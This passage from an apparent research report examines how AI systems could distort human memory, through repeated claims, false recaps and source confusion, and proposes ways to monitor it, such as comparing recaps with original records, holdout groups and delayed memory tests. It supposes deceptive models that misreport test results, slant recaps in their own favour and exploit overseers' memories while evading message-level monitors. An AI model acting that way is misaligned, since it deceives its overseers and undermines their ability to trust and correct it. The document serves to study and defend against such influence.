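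People outside the company can also use AI to influence the public. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes groups of AI agents that work together towards a goal with little human oversight. The agents keep their own identities and memories, vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and can operate on several platforms.

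When a swarm repeats a claim through many accounts, people may believe it both because it is familiar and because others seem to agree. If they later learn that one operator ran all the accounts, the apparent agreement is no longer evidence for the claim, but the claim may still feel familiar. No experiment has yet measured how much belief would remain.

A swarm could also reach people through their AI assistants. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects training data for language models. If false accounts of events enter the data this way, an assistant may repeat them even if neither the model nor its operator intends to deceive anyone.

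Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that most of the harms they describe are projections. Earlier campaigns also give reason for caution about predicting large effects. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that operation, and AI could produce more varied messages at lower cost. But a swarm of AI agents would still have to find an audience, while an assistant already has one because people come to it with questions.

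Rival messages may limit these effects. If each side repeats its own account of a scandal, both may become familiar and neither may gain much. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because social media rewards outrage and honest campaigners won't use deception. False memories are also hard to counter, because nobody will think to contradict an invented event until they learn that people believe it happened. Competition between news outlets, assistants and political parties should still offer some protection once a false claim is prominent enough for someone to challenge.

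Whether anyone notices the influence will depend on where it takes place. Researchers can question a public assistant thousands of times and compare its answers, but they can't see most private conversations. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms may also evade tools that look for accounts behaving in suspiciously similar ways.

### Why not simply lie or argue?

A deceptive AI may not need to exploit memory, because AI systems are already good at changing people's minds by argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Three leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

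In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, talking with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect had not faded after two months. The chatbot argued against false beliefs, and it is unclear whether arguments for false claims would have an equally lasting effect.

The effect of repetition seems to fade faster than the effect of conversation. In the trivia experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the effect of repetition fell from about 11% of the rating scale to 2% within a month. A conversation with GPT-4o moved political opinions by about 10% of the scale, and the effect was still about 4% of the scale after a month. The comparison is rough, because people may hold on to trivia and political opinions differently. But it suggests that a deceiver who has someone's attention for nine minutes has little reason to prefer repetition to conversation.

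Arguments can also persuade people without being honest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Lying may be even easier, because an agent that worked unobserved can falsely report that a test passed without changing anyone's memory.

Exploiting an overseer's memory would be more useful to a deceptive model when an open argument would attract attention. An overseer who hears an unexpected case for releasing a model can ask for evidence, but may not think a passing reference to an earlier approval is worth checking. Exploiting memory would also help when the claim is about something the overseer said or saw, because an outright lie might conflict with what they remember.

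An AI agent may repeat a lie in later reports just to stay consistent with earlier ones. Memory effects could then keep people believing the lie for longer, even if the model has no knowledge of these effects and no plan to exploit them.

### The weakest premise for each group

The argument that a model could mislead overseers in this way is weakest in assuming that the model would come to exploit memory in particular. Studies have shown that training can teach models to misreport their actions, but those studies did not reward models for changing what people remember. A deceptive model could usually mislead an overseer more easily by lying about work that nobody watched. The assumption would be more plausible if companies trained models on ratings that people gave days or weeks after the work, because a false memory that favoured the model could then raise its rating.

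An operator could have a motive to use a model to mislead the public, and many people accept AI summaries without checking them. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that laboratory effects carry over to ordinary life. Slanted summaries shifted opinions slightly right after people read them, but outside the laboratory people also hear rival accounts and have months to forget the summary. It is still unknown whether an AI account of a public event can replace people's memory of it for long enough to affect a decision such as a vote.

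## What monitoring would detect influence through memory

A monitor that checks an AI system's messages one at a time can easily miss influence through memory, because no single message has to look suspicious. Suppose an agent repeats in ten progress reports that a component has passed its tests. A filter is unlikely to flag any of them, because the claim is plausible and comes without threats, flattery or emotional pressure. But after reading the claim ten times, the reviewer may feel sure of it without ever having checked it.

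A filter checks a message within seconds, but the reviewer may not misremember the tests until weeks later. Nobody could predict the error from the message alone, because it also depends on what the reviewer saw, what they have forgotten and what else they read in the meantime. A company would therefore have to compare messages over time and test the memory of the people who read them.

### What each weakness leaves behind

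Exploiting each of the three weaknesses should leave a different trace in what people remember and believe, but any of these traces can also have an innocent cause.

| Weakness | Trace | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation effect | People's errors about an event match the AI system's version | People guessed, and the AI system's version was the most plausible guess |
| Truth effect | Belief in a claim rises with the number of times people have encountered it | Well-supported claims come up more often |
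| Source amnesia | People can't say where they learned a claim, or name the wrong source | People forgot a reliable source in the ordinary way |

Errors that match a false recap are evidence of its influence only if people could have made other errors. If a company asks a reviewer whether a test passed or failed, there is only one wrong answer, so every error will match. A question with four wrong answers is more useful. If reviewers guess evenly among those four, about a quarter of their errors will match the recap by chance. If three-quarters match, the recap probably influenced them. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the company should also ask people who never read the recap.

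To detect the truth effect, a company should compare people who have never encountered a claim with people who have encountered it a few times. In the experiments by Hassan and Barber, most of the rise in belief came from the first few exposures. Comparing people who had read a claim 10 times with people who had read it 30 times might therefore show no difference, even if repetition had already convinced both groups.

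Remembering the wrong source for a piece of information is more revealing than remembering no source. Suppose a reviewer says they looked at a test result themselves, but the company's access records show that they never opened the file. They may have seen it on a colleague's screen, but if not, they have probably mistaken something they read in a report for something they saw. No published experiment has checked people's memories against access records in this way, but companies that keep such records could try it cheaply.

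### Comparing accounts with the original record

The most direct check on an AI system is to compare its later accounts of what someone said, did or saw with an original record that the system cannot edit. The company has to save this record at the time of the event. A checker then compares each of the system's claims about the past with the record and marks the claim as correct, contradicted or unsupported.

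One error says little about why it happened, but many errors may lean in one direction. For each error, the company could show a judge the recorded version and the AI system's version, without saying which is which, and ask which makes the system look better. Suppose the judges find 40 errors that make a difference to how the system looks, and 31 of them favour it. If errors were equally likely to go either way, chance would predict 20. The probability of 31 or more is

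[C(40, 31) + C(40, 32) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 40. Random mistakes would therefore produce a lean this strong about once in 3,000 such tests.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If an agent misreads one result and copies the mistake into 12 later reports, the company should count it as one error so that a single accident doesn't look like a pattern.

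It also assumes that random errors would split evenly, but the split depends on the actual results. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 tests passed and 10 failed. If the agent misreported results at random, about nine in ten errors would turn a pass into a failure and make the agent look worse. The company would then expect only four of 40 errors to be favourable, and even 20 would be suspicious. After a week of mostly failures, it would expect more than 20. The company could estimate the number to expect by having people or a different AI system summarise the same records.

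Even a strong lean could come from flattery or general optimism, so it does not show intent. The company could test for general optimism by asking the model to summarise another system's work. If the errors favour that system just as much, optimism is a better explanation than self-interest. But a model that favours only itself could have picked up the habit in training without planning anything. The lean is a problem for reviewers who rely on the recaps whatever its cause, so the company should fix it without waiting to establish the motive.

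### Omissions and repeated claims

A recap can mislead readers by omitting important events, even if every sentence agrees with the record. To check for omissions, a checker uses the record to list the events that a fair account should mention, then looks for them in the recap. Making the list before reading the recap prevents the checker from deciding afterwards that whatever is missing was important. In the study of AI summaries of a car accident, the researchers also listed the central details in advance.

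Every recap omits something, so the number of omissions matters less than which events are missing. Suppose the list contains 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable events, and the recap mentions nine favourable and four unfavourable ones. A random choice of 13 events from the list would include at least nine favourable ones about 3% of the time. One such recap is weak evidence, because a company that reads hundreds will find several by chance. The same imbalance in most recaps over a month would be hard to explain as luck.

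To measure repetition, the company would have to count how often each person encounters the same claim across sessions. A reviewer might read in a recap that a component is safe, then read it again in a chat and a third time in a colleague's AI-written email. If the company counted each session separately, it would find only one mention in each. It would also have to group claims by meaning so that the count includes paraphrases.

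A monitor that counts repeated claims should flag those that lack support in the record, rather than every claim with a high count. An assistant may mention a project's deadline every day because people need to know it. The monitor should flag an unsupported claim after only a few repetitions, since later ones add little to belief. Nobody has tested whether this proposed counter would predict what people come to believe.

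### Testing what people remember

Checks on output can find slanted accounts, but they can't show whether anyone's memory changed. Asking people whether AI influenced them isn't enough either. In *First Impressions*, 278 people judged products after seeing Amazon's AI summaries and user reviews, and both influenced their opinions. Participants said they preferred the reviews but often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

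A better approach is to record what people remember before they consult the AI system. A reviewer could write a short account of a test run on the day they see it, and the company would store the account where the AI system cannot access it. A month later, the reviewer would describe the run again. If the second account had moved away from both the first account and the record of the run, and towards the AI system's version, the system would be a likely cause of the change.

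The early account has to be recorded before the person uses an AI tool, which may become harder to arrange. People now use tools based on language models in medicine, journalism and legal drafting, and to write police reports and eyewitness statements (Zhou, 2026). If a witness uses such a tool to write their first statement, there is no earlier account to compare it with.

Writing an early account of what they remember might also make reviewers easier to mislead. In the experiment with the burglary film *Rififi*, people who took a memory test before they heard a false account were more easily misled by it. Reviewers would at least have their own notes to consult, which the people in that experiment did not.

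The company should test reviewers more than once because the effects develop at different speeds. In the experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the truth effect was largest on the same day, whereas people need time to forget where a claim came from. Tests on the same day, after a week and after a month would cover both. Each test should use different details, since a question can suggest an idea to a reviewer. It should also include false details that no one has mentioned, to measure how often reviewers accept one by guessing.

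A monitor could also ask about sources, as Zindulka and colleagues did. Reviewers would say whether they saw something themselves, heard it from a colleague or read it in an AI summary, and how sure they are. Institutions already rely on this kind of memory. Zindulka and colleagues note that courts may ask lawyers which parts of a document came from AI, sometimes months after filing. They also mention HaLLMark, a writing tool that records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. A monitor could check reviewers' answers against such records.

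Delayed tests raise an ethical problem. A company that finds a false detail in a recap should correct it, but an immediate correction makes it impossible to measure what reviewers would have believed a month later. The company could immediately correct any error that might affect a decision and use only trivial errors for the delayed tests, though it would then learn less about the errors that matter most.

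### Comparing people who saw the output with people who did not

Reviewers' beliefs change for many reasons. They talk to colleagues, read other documents and forget things. To isolate the effect of an AI system, the company needs a holdout group, meaning people chosen at random who do not receive the output under test. It can then estimate the effect as

effect = (*E*₂ − *E*₁) − (*H*₂ − *H*₁),

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the average belief of the exposed group before and after, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the same averages for the holdout group. Suppose reviewers rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that a component is safe. The average rises from 50 to 68 among those who read the AI system's reports and from 50 to 58 among those who don't. The estimated effect is 18 − 8, or 10 points.

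This estimate includes beliefs that reviewers formed because the reports gave them a good argument. To find out how much of the change came through memory, the company would also have to ask reviewers what they believed, and why, right after they read the reports. If the groups did not differ then but differed by 10 points a month later, memory would be a likely explanation. If they already differed by 10 points right after reading, the reviewers may have just believed the reports.

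A single question requires a large group. In the robbery experiment, people who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted 36.8% of the false details a week later, compared with 20.4% of the control group. We can treat these figures as the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ that a person accepts one false detail. The number of people needed in each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

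The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 115 people per group, and a slightly more cautious version gives 118, so the company would need about 120 in each group. If the chatbot's effect were half as large, the company would need about 430 in each.

Few oversight teams have 240 members. A small team could instead test each person many times, giving them AI recaps of some events but not others. If 12 reviewers each answered one question about each of 10 events with a recap and 10 without, the team would have 120 answers of each kind. Because each reviewer's answers with recaps are compared with their own answers without them, a few reviewers with poor memories wouldn't distort the comparison. However, one reviewer's answers about similar events are not fully independent, so the team would probably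 need more than 20 answers from each. The result would also apply mainly to those 12 people.

How long the test takes depends on how often the recaps are wrong. Suppose the 12 reviewers each receive 40 recaps a day, and the company withholds 5% of them at random. Each reviewer would then read the logs for two events a day, which would take 20 minutes at 10 minutes per log. The AI system would still write the withheld recaps, so that the company could find their errors and ask about the same kinds of detail whether or not reviewers had seen the recap. If one recap in 20 contained a false detail, the company would withhold about 1.2 false details a day and take 100 working days to reach 120. Testing more of the recaps that reviewers saw would shorten this somewhat.

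No published study has used this design with people who oversee AI systems. Reviewers who expect a memory test may read more carefully, so the test could underestimate the usual effect. The extra care would itself be a benefit if it lasted, but the protection people get from judging accuracy seems to fade within days.

### What developers test now

Some AI developers already test whether their models can manipulate people. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds at which a model might cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One threshold is for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". Google calls this threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also assesses persuasion and manipulation, one of seven areas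 of risk listed in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied its test to the model in a study with 610 people. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro changed views more than the flashcards did on most measures, but no more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the threshold.

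*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more fully. It reports nine studies on public policy, investments and dietary supplements, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while the rest read cards that argued for one side. Everyone rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

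The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation but told it to use manipulative tactics in only half of them. They used a language model to look for eight such tactics in the public policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had been told to use them and 8.8% when it hadn't. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief, although this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

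This is the best available evidence that counting suspicious messages is a poor way to measure influence. A monitor that flagged manipulative tactics would have rated one version more than three times as bad as the other, though their effects were similar. The eight tactics also do not include repeating a claim or misreporting an earlier conversation; the closest is making people doubt their own perception. A model could therefore mislead people through their memory without using any of the eight.

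Akbulut and colleagues measured belief right after the conversation, so their results can't show whether it later grew or faded, or whether people forgot where it came from. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI conversations with 1,035 people, has the same limitation. It calls for follow-up to find out whether people had changed their minds or were only going along with the chatbot for the moment.

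Later tests are feasible. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured political opinions a month after conversations with GPT-4o, and the robbery study tested memory after a week. Google has released the materials for its studies, so other researchers could rerun them, then invite participants back and ask what they believe and where they learned it. If they kept Google's debriefing, in which participants watched a video, read an explanation and passed a quiz before leaving, a test a week later would measure what remained after that correction. Postponing the debriefing would show the full effect but leave people with a manipulated belief for a week, which an ethics committee might allow only for harmless topics.

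*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) lists audio, video, images and models that act as agents as Google DeepMind's next subjects for this research, but not delayed tests. The company still treats manipulation as a separate risk, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on it that includes testing by outside groups.

A test for influence through memory would also need more than one session. In Google's studies, participants talked to the chatbot only once, so it had no earlier conversation to misreport. Researchers could add a second session in which the chatbot summarises the first, compare that summary with the transcript, and later test what participants remember. They should run one version without instructions to mislead, because the main uncertainty about misaligned models is whether they would mislead people unprompted.

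### Tying summaries to their source

Lawyers face a similar problem when they use AI to summarise depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that helps lawyers check these summaries. A language model extracts the key facts from a transcript and attaches the page and line numbers where each appears. It then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. Clicking on a citation takes the reader to the passage.

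The prototype can also catch a claim that goes slightly beyond its source. In one example, a summary describes a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The witness mentioned $10 million, but the cited passage doesn't connect that figure to life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. A reader might otherwise have remembered the policy as part of the testimony.

This prototype checks for both contradictions and omissions, which makes it close to what an overseer would need. Its main weakness is that a language model lists the facts to check. If the model overlooks an awkward fact, the prototype won't report it as missing. Farzi and colleagues used one Claude model to write the summaries and another to check them, and related models may miss the same things. A company could reduce this risk by having people list the facts for a random sample of documents.

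Farzi and colleagues describe a demonstration rather than an experiment, so it is unclear whether lawyers who use the prototype make fewer mistakes. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. These changes are an improvement only if the experts still caught the errors. People who trust a summary more and spend less time on it could also remember more of its mistakes.

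### AI-drafted police reports

Police officers in the United States have begun using AI tools such as Axon's Draft One to write incident reports. An officer who later testifies may rely on the report to remember the incident, so an AI error could become part of the testimony. In California State Senate material on a bill to regulate these tools, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warns that police narratives often "become the default truth".

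Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill, SB 524, into law on 10 October 2025, making California the first US state to require such disclosure, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Since 1 January 2026, police who use AI to write a report have had to say so on every page. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, adds that they must name the program and that an officer must sign to confirm that the report is accurate.

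The most useful rule for detecting influence through memory is California's requirement that police keep the AI-written first draft of a report for as long as the official report. The California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document produced solely by AI, and the law does not treat it as the officer's own statement. Police must also keep an audit trail that links the report to the original body-camera footage or audio (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*). EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, explains that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can use the draft to see which parts the computer wrote. Before the law, EFF had complained that the tools were designed to obscure this.

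An auditor can now compare the footage, the AI draft and the signed report. If the officer corrected an error in the draft, the check worked. If the error is still in the signed report, the auditor knows where it came from, but not whether the officer overlooked it or now remembers the incident that way. The records that SB 524 protects do not resolve this, because they do not include an account the officer gave before reading the draft. A short spoken statement at the scene could provide one. It would matter most for things the camera missed, such as what the officer saw outside the frame.

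Comparing a report with the footage seems to protect memory. In their police-report experiment, Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards against the AI's errors, which were actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. They call these largely effective in their journal abstract but call the protection partial in their Barcelona conference abstract. Both descriptions fit a large but incomplete reduction in the errors' influence. The errors had more influence on people who identified strongly with the police. Participants had only one report to check, and an officer at the end of a shift may be less thorough.

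### Privacy, false alarms and what a monitor cannot see

Counting repeated claims across sessions requires reading much of what a person discusses with an AI system. That may be acceptable for a safety reviewer's work account, but for members of the public it would mean storing or analysing private conversations about health, politics and family. A provider could instead keep only anonymous counts of claims about public events, or recruit volunteers who agree to share their conversations and take memory tests. Volunteers may differ from other users, but their data could still reveal a large effect.

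Memory tests can also make reviewers feel that they are being assessed. If managers use the results to judge performance, reviewers have a reason to look up the answers or claim to remember a source. The company would get more honest answers if someone outside the reviewers' line of management ran the tests and reported only group averages.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. Suppose a company tests the errors of 200 agents every week, which makes 10,400 tests a year. If it raises an alarm whenever chance alone would produce a lean that large less than 5% of the time, it can expect about 520 false alarms a year even if no agent is biased. With a threshold as strict as the 31-of-40 example, it can expect three or four, but it will also miss more real problems, particularly in agents that make few errors. The company could use a loose threshold to decide which agents to investigate further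 and a strict one before it accuses anyone or withdraws a system.

An automated check could compare every recap with the logs, with people checking a sample. Delayed tests and holdout groups take much more of reviewers' time, so they make more sense as occasional studies or when the automated checks have found that the recaps favor one side. Waiting for the memory tests before acting on false recaps would be a mistake, since reviewers can stop reading the recaps at once, whereas later corrections repair only part of the damage.

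A monitor can miss claims that reach a reviewer through sources it doesn't observe, such as a personal assistant at home, a search summary or a colleague who read an AI-written report. Claims passed on by colleagues can also distort the holdout comparison. In the example above, belief rose by eight points in the holdout group. If it rose because exposed colleagues repeated the claim, the AI system caused that increase too, and subtracting it underestimates the system's effect. The company could limit such conversations by assigning whole teams to each condition, but with six teams it would have only three per condition, too few for a precise estimate.

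A false claim can reach a member of the public through several assistants and hundreds of social media accounts, and no provider can see all of them. Researchers could regularly ask a random sample of people about recent public events, some of them invented, and record which sources each person uses. If a false memory were more common among one assistant's users, that would be a reason to examine what the assistant had told them. It would not prove that the assistant was responsible, because people choose their assistants, and one assistant's users may differ from another's in politics, age or the news they follow.
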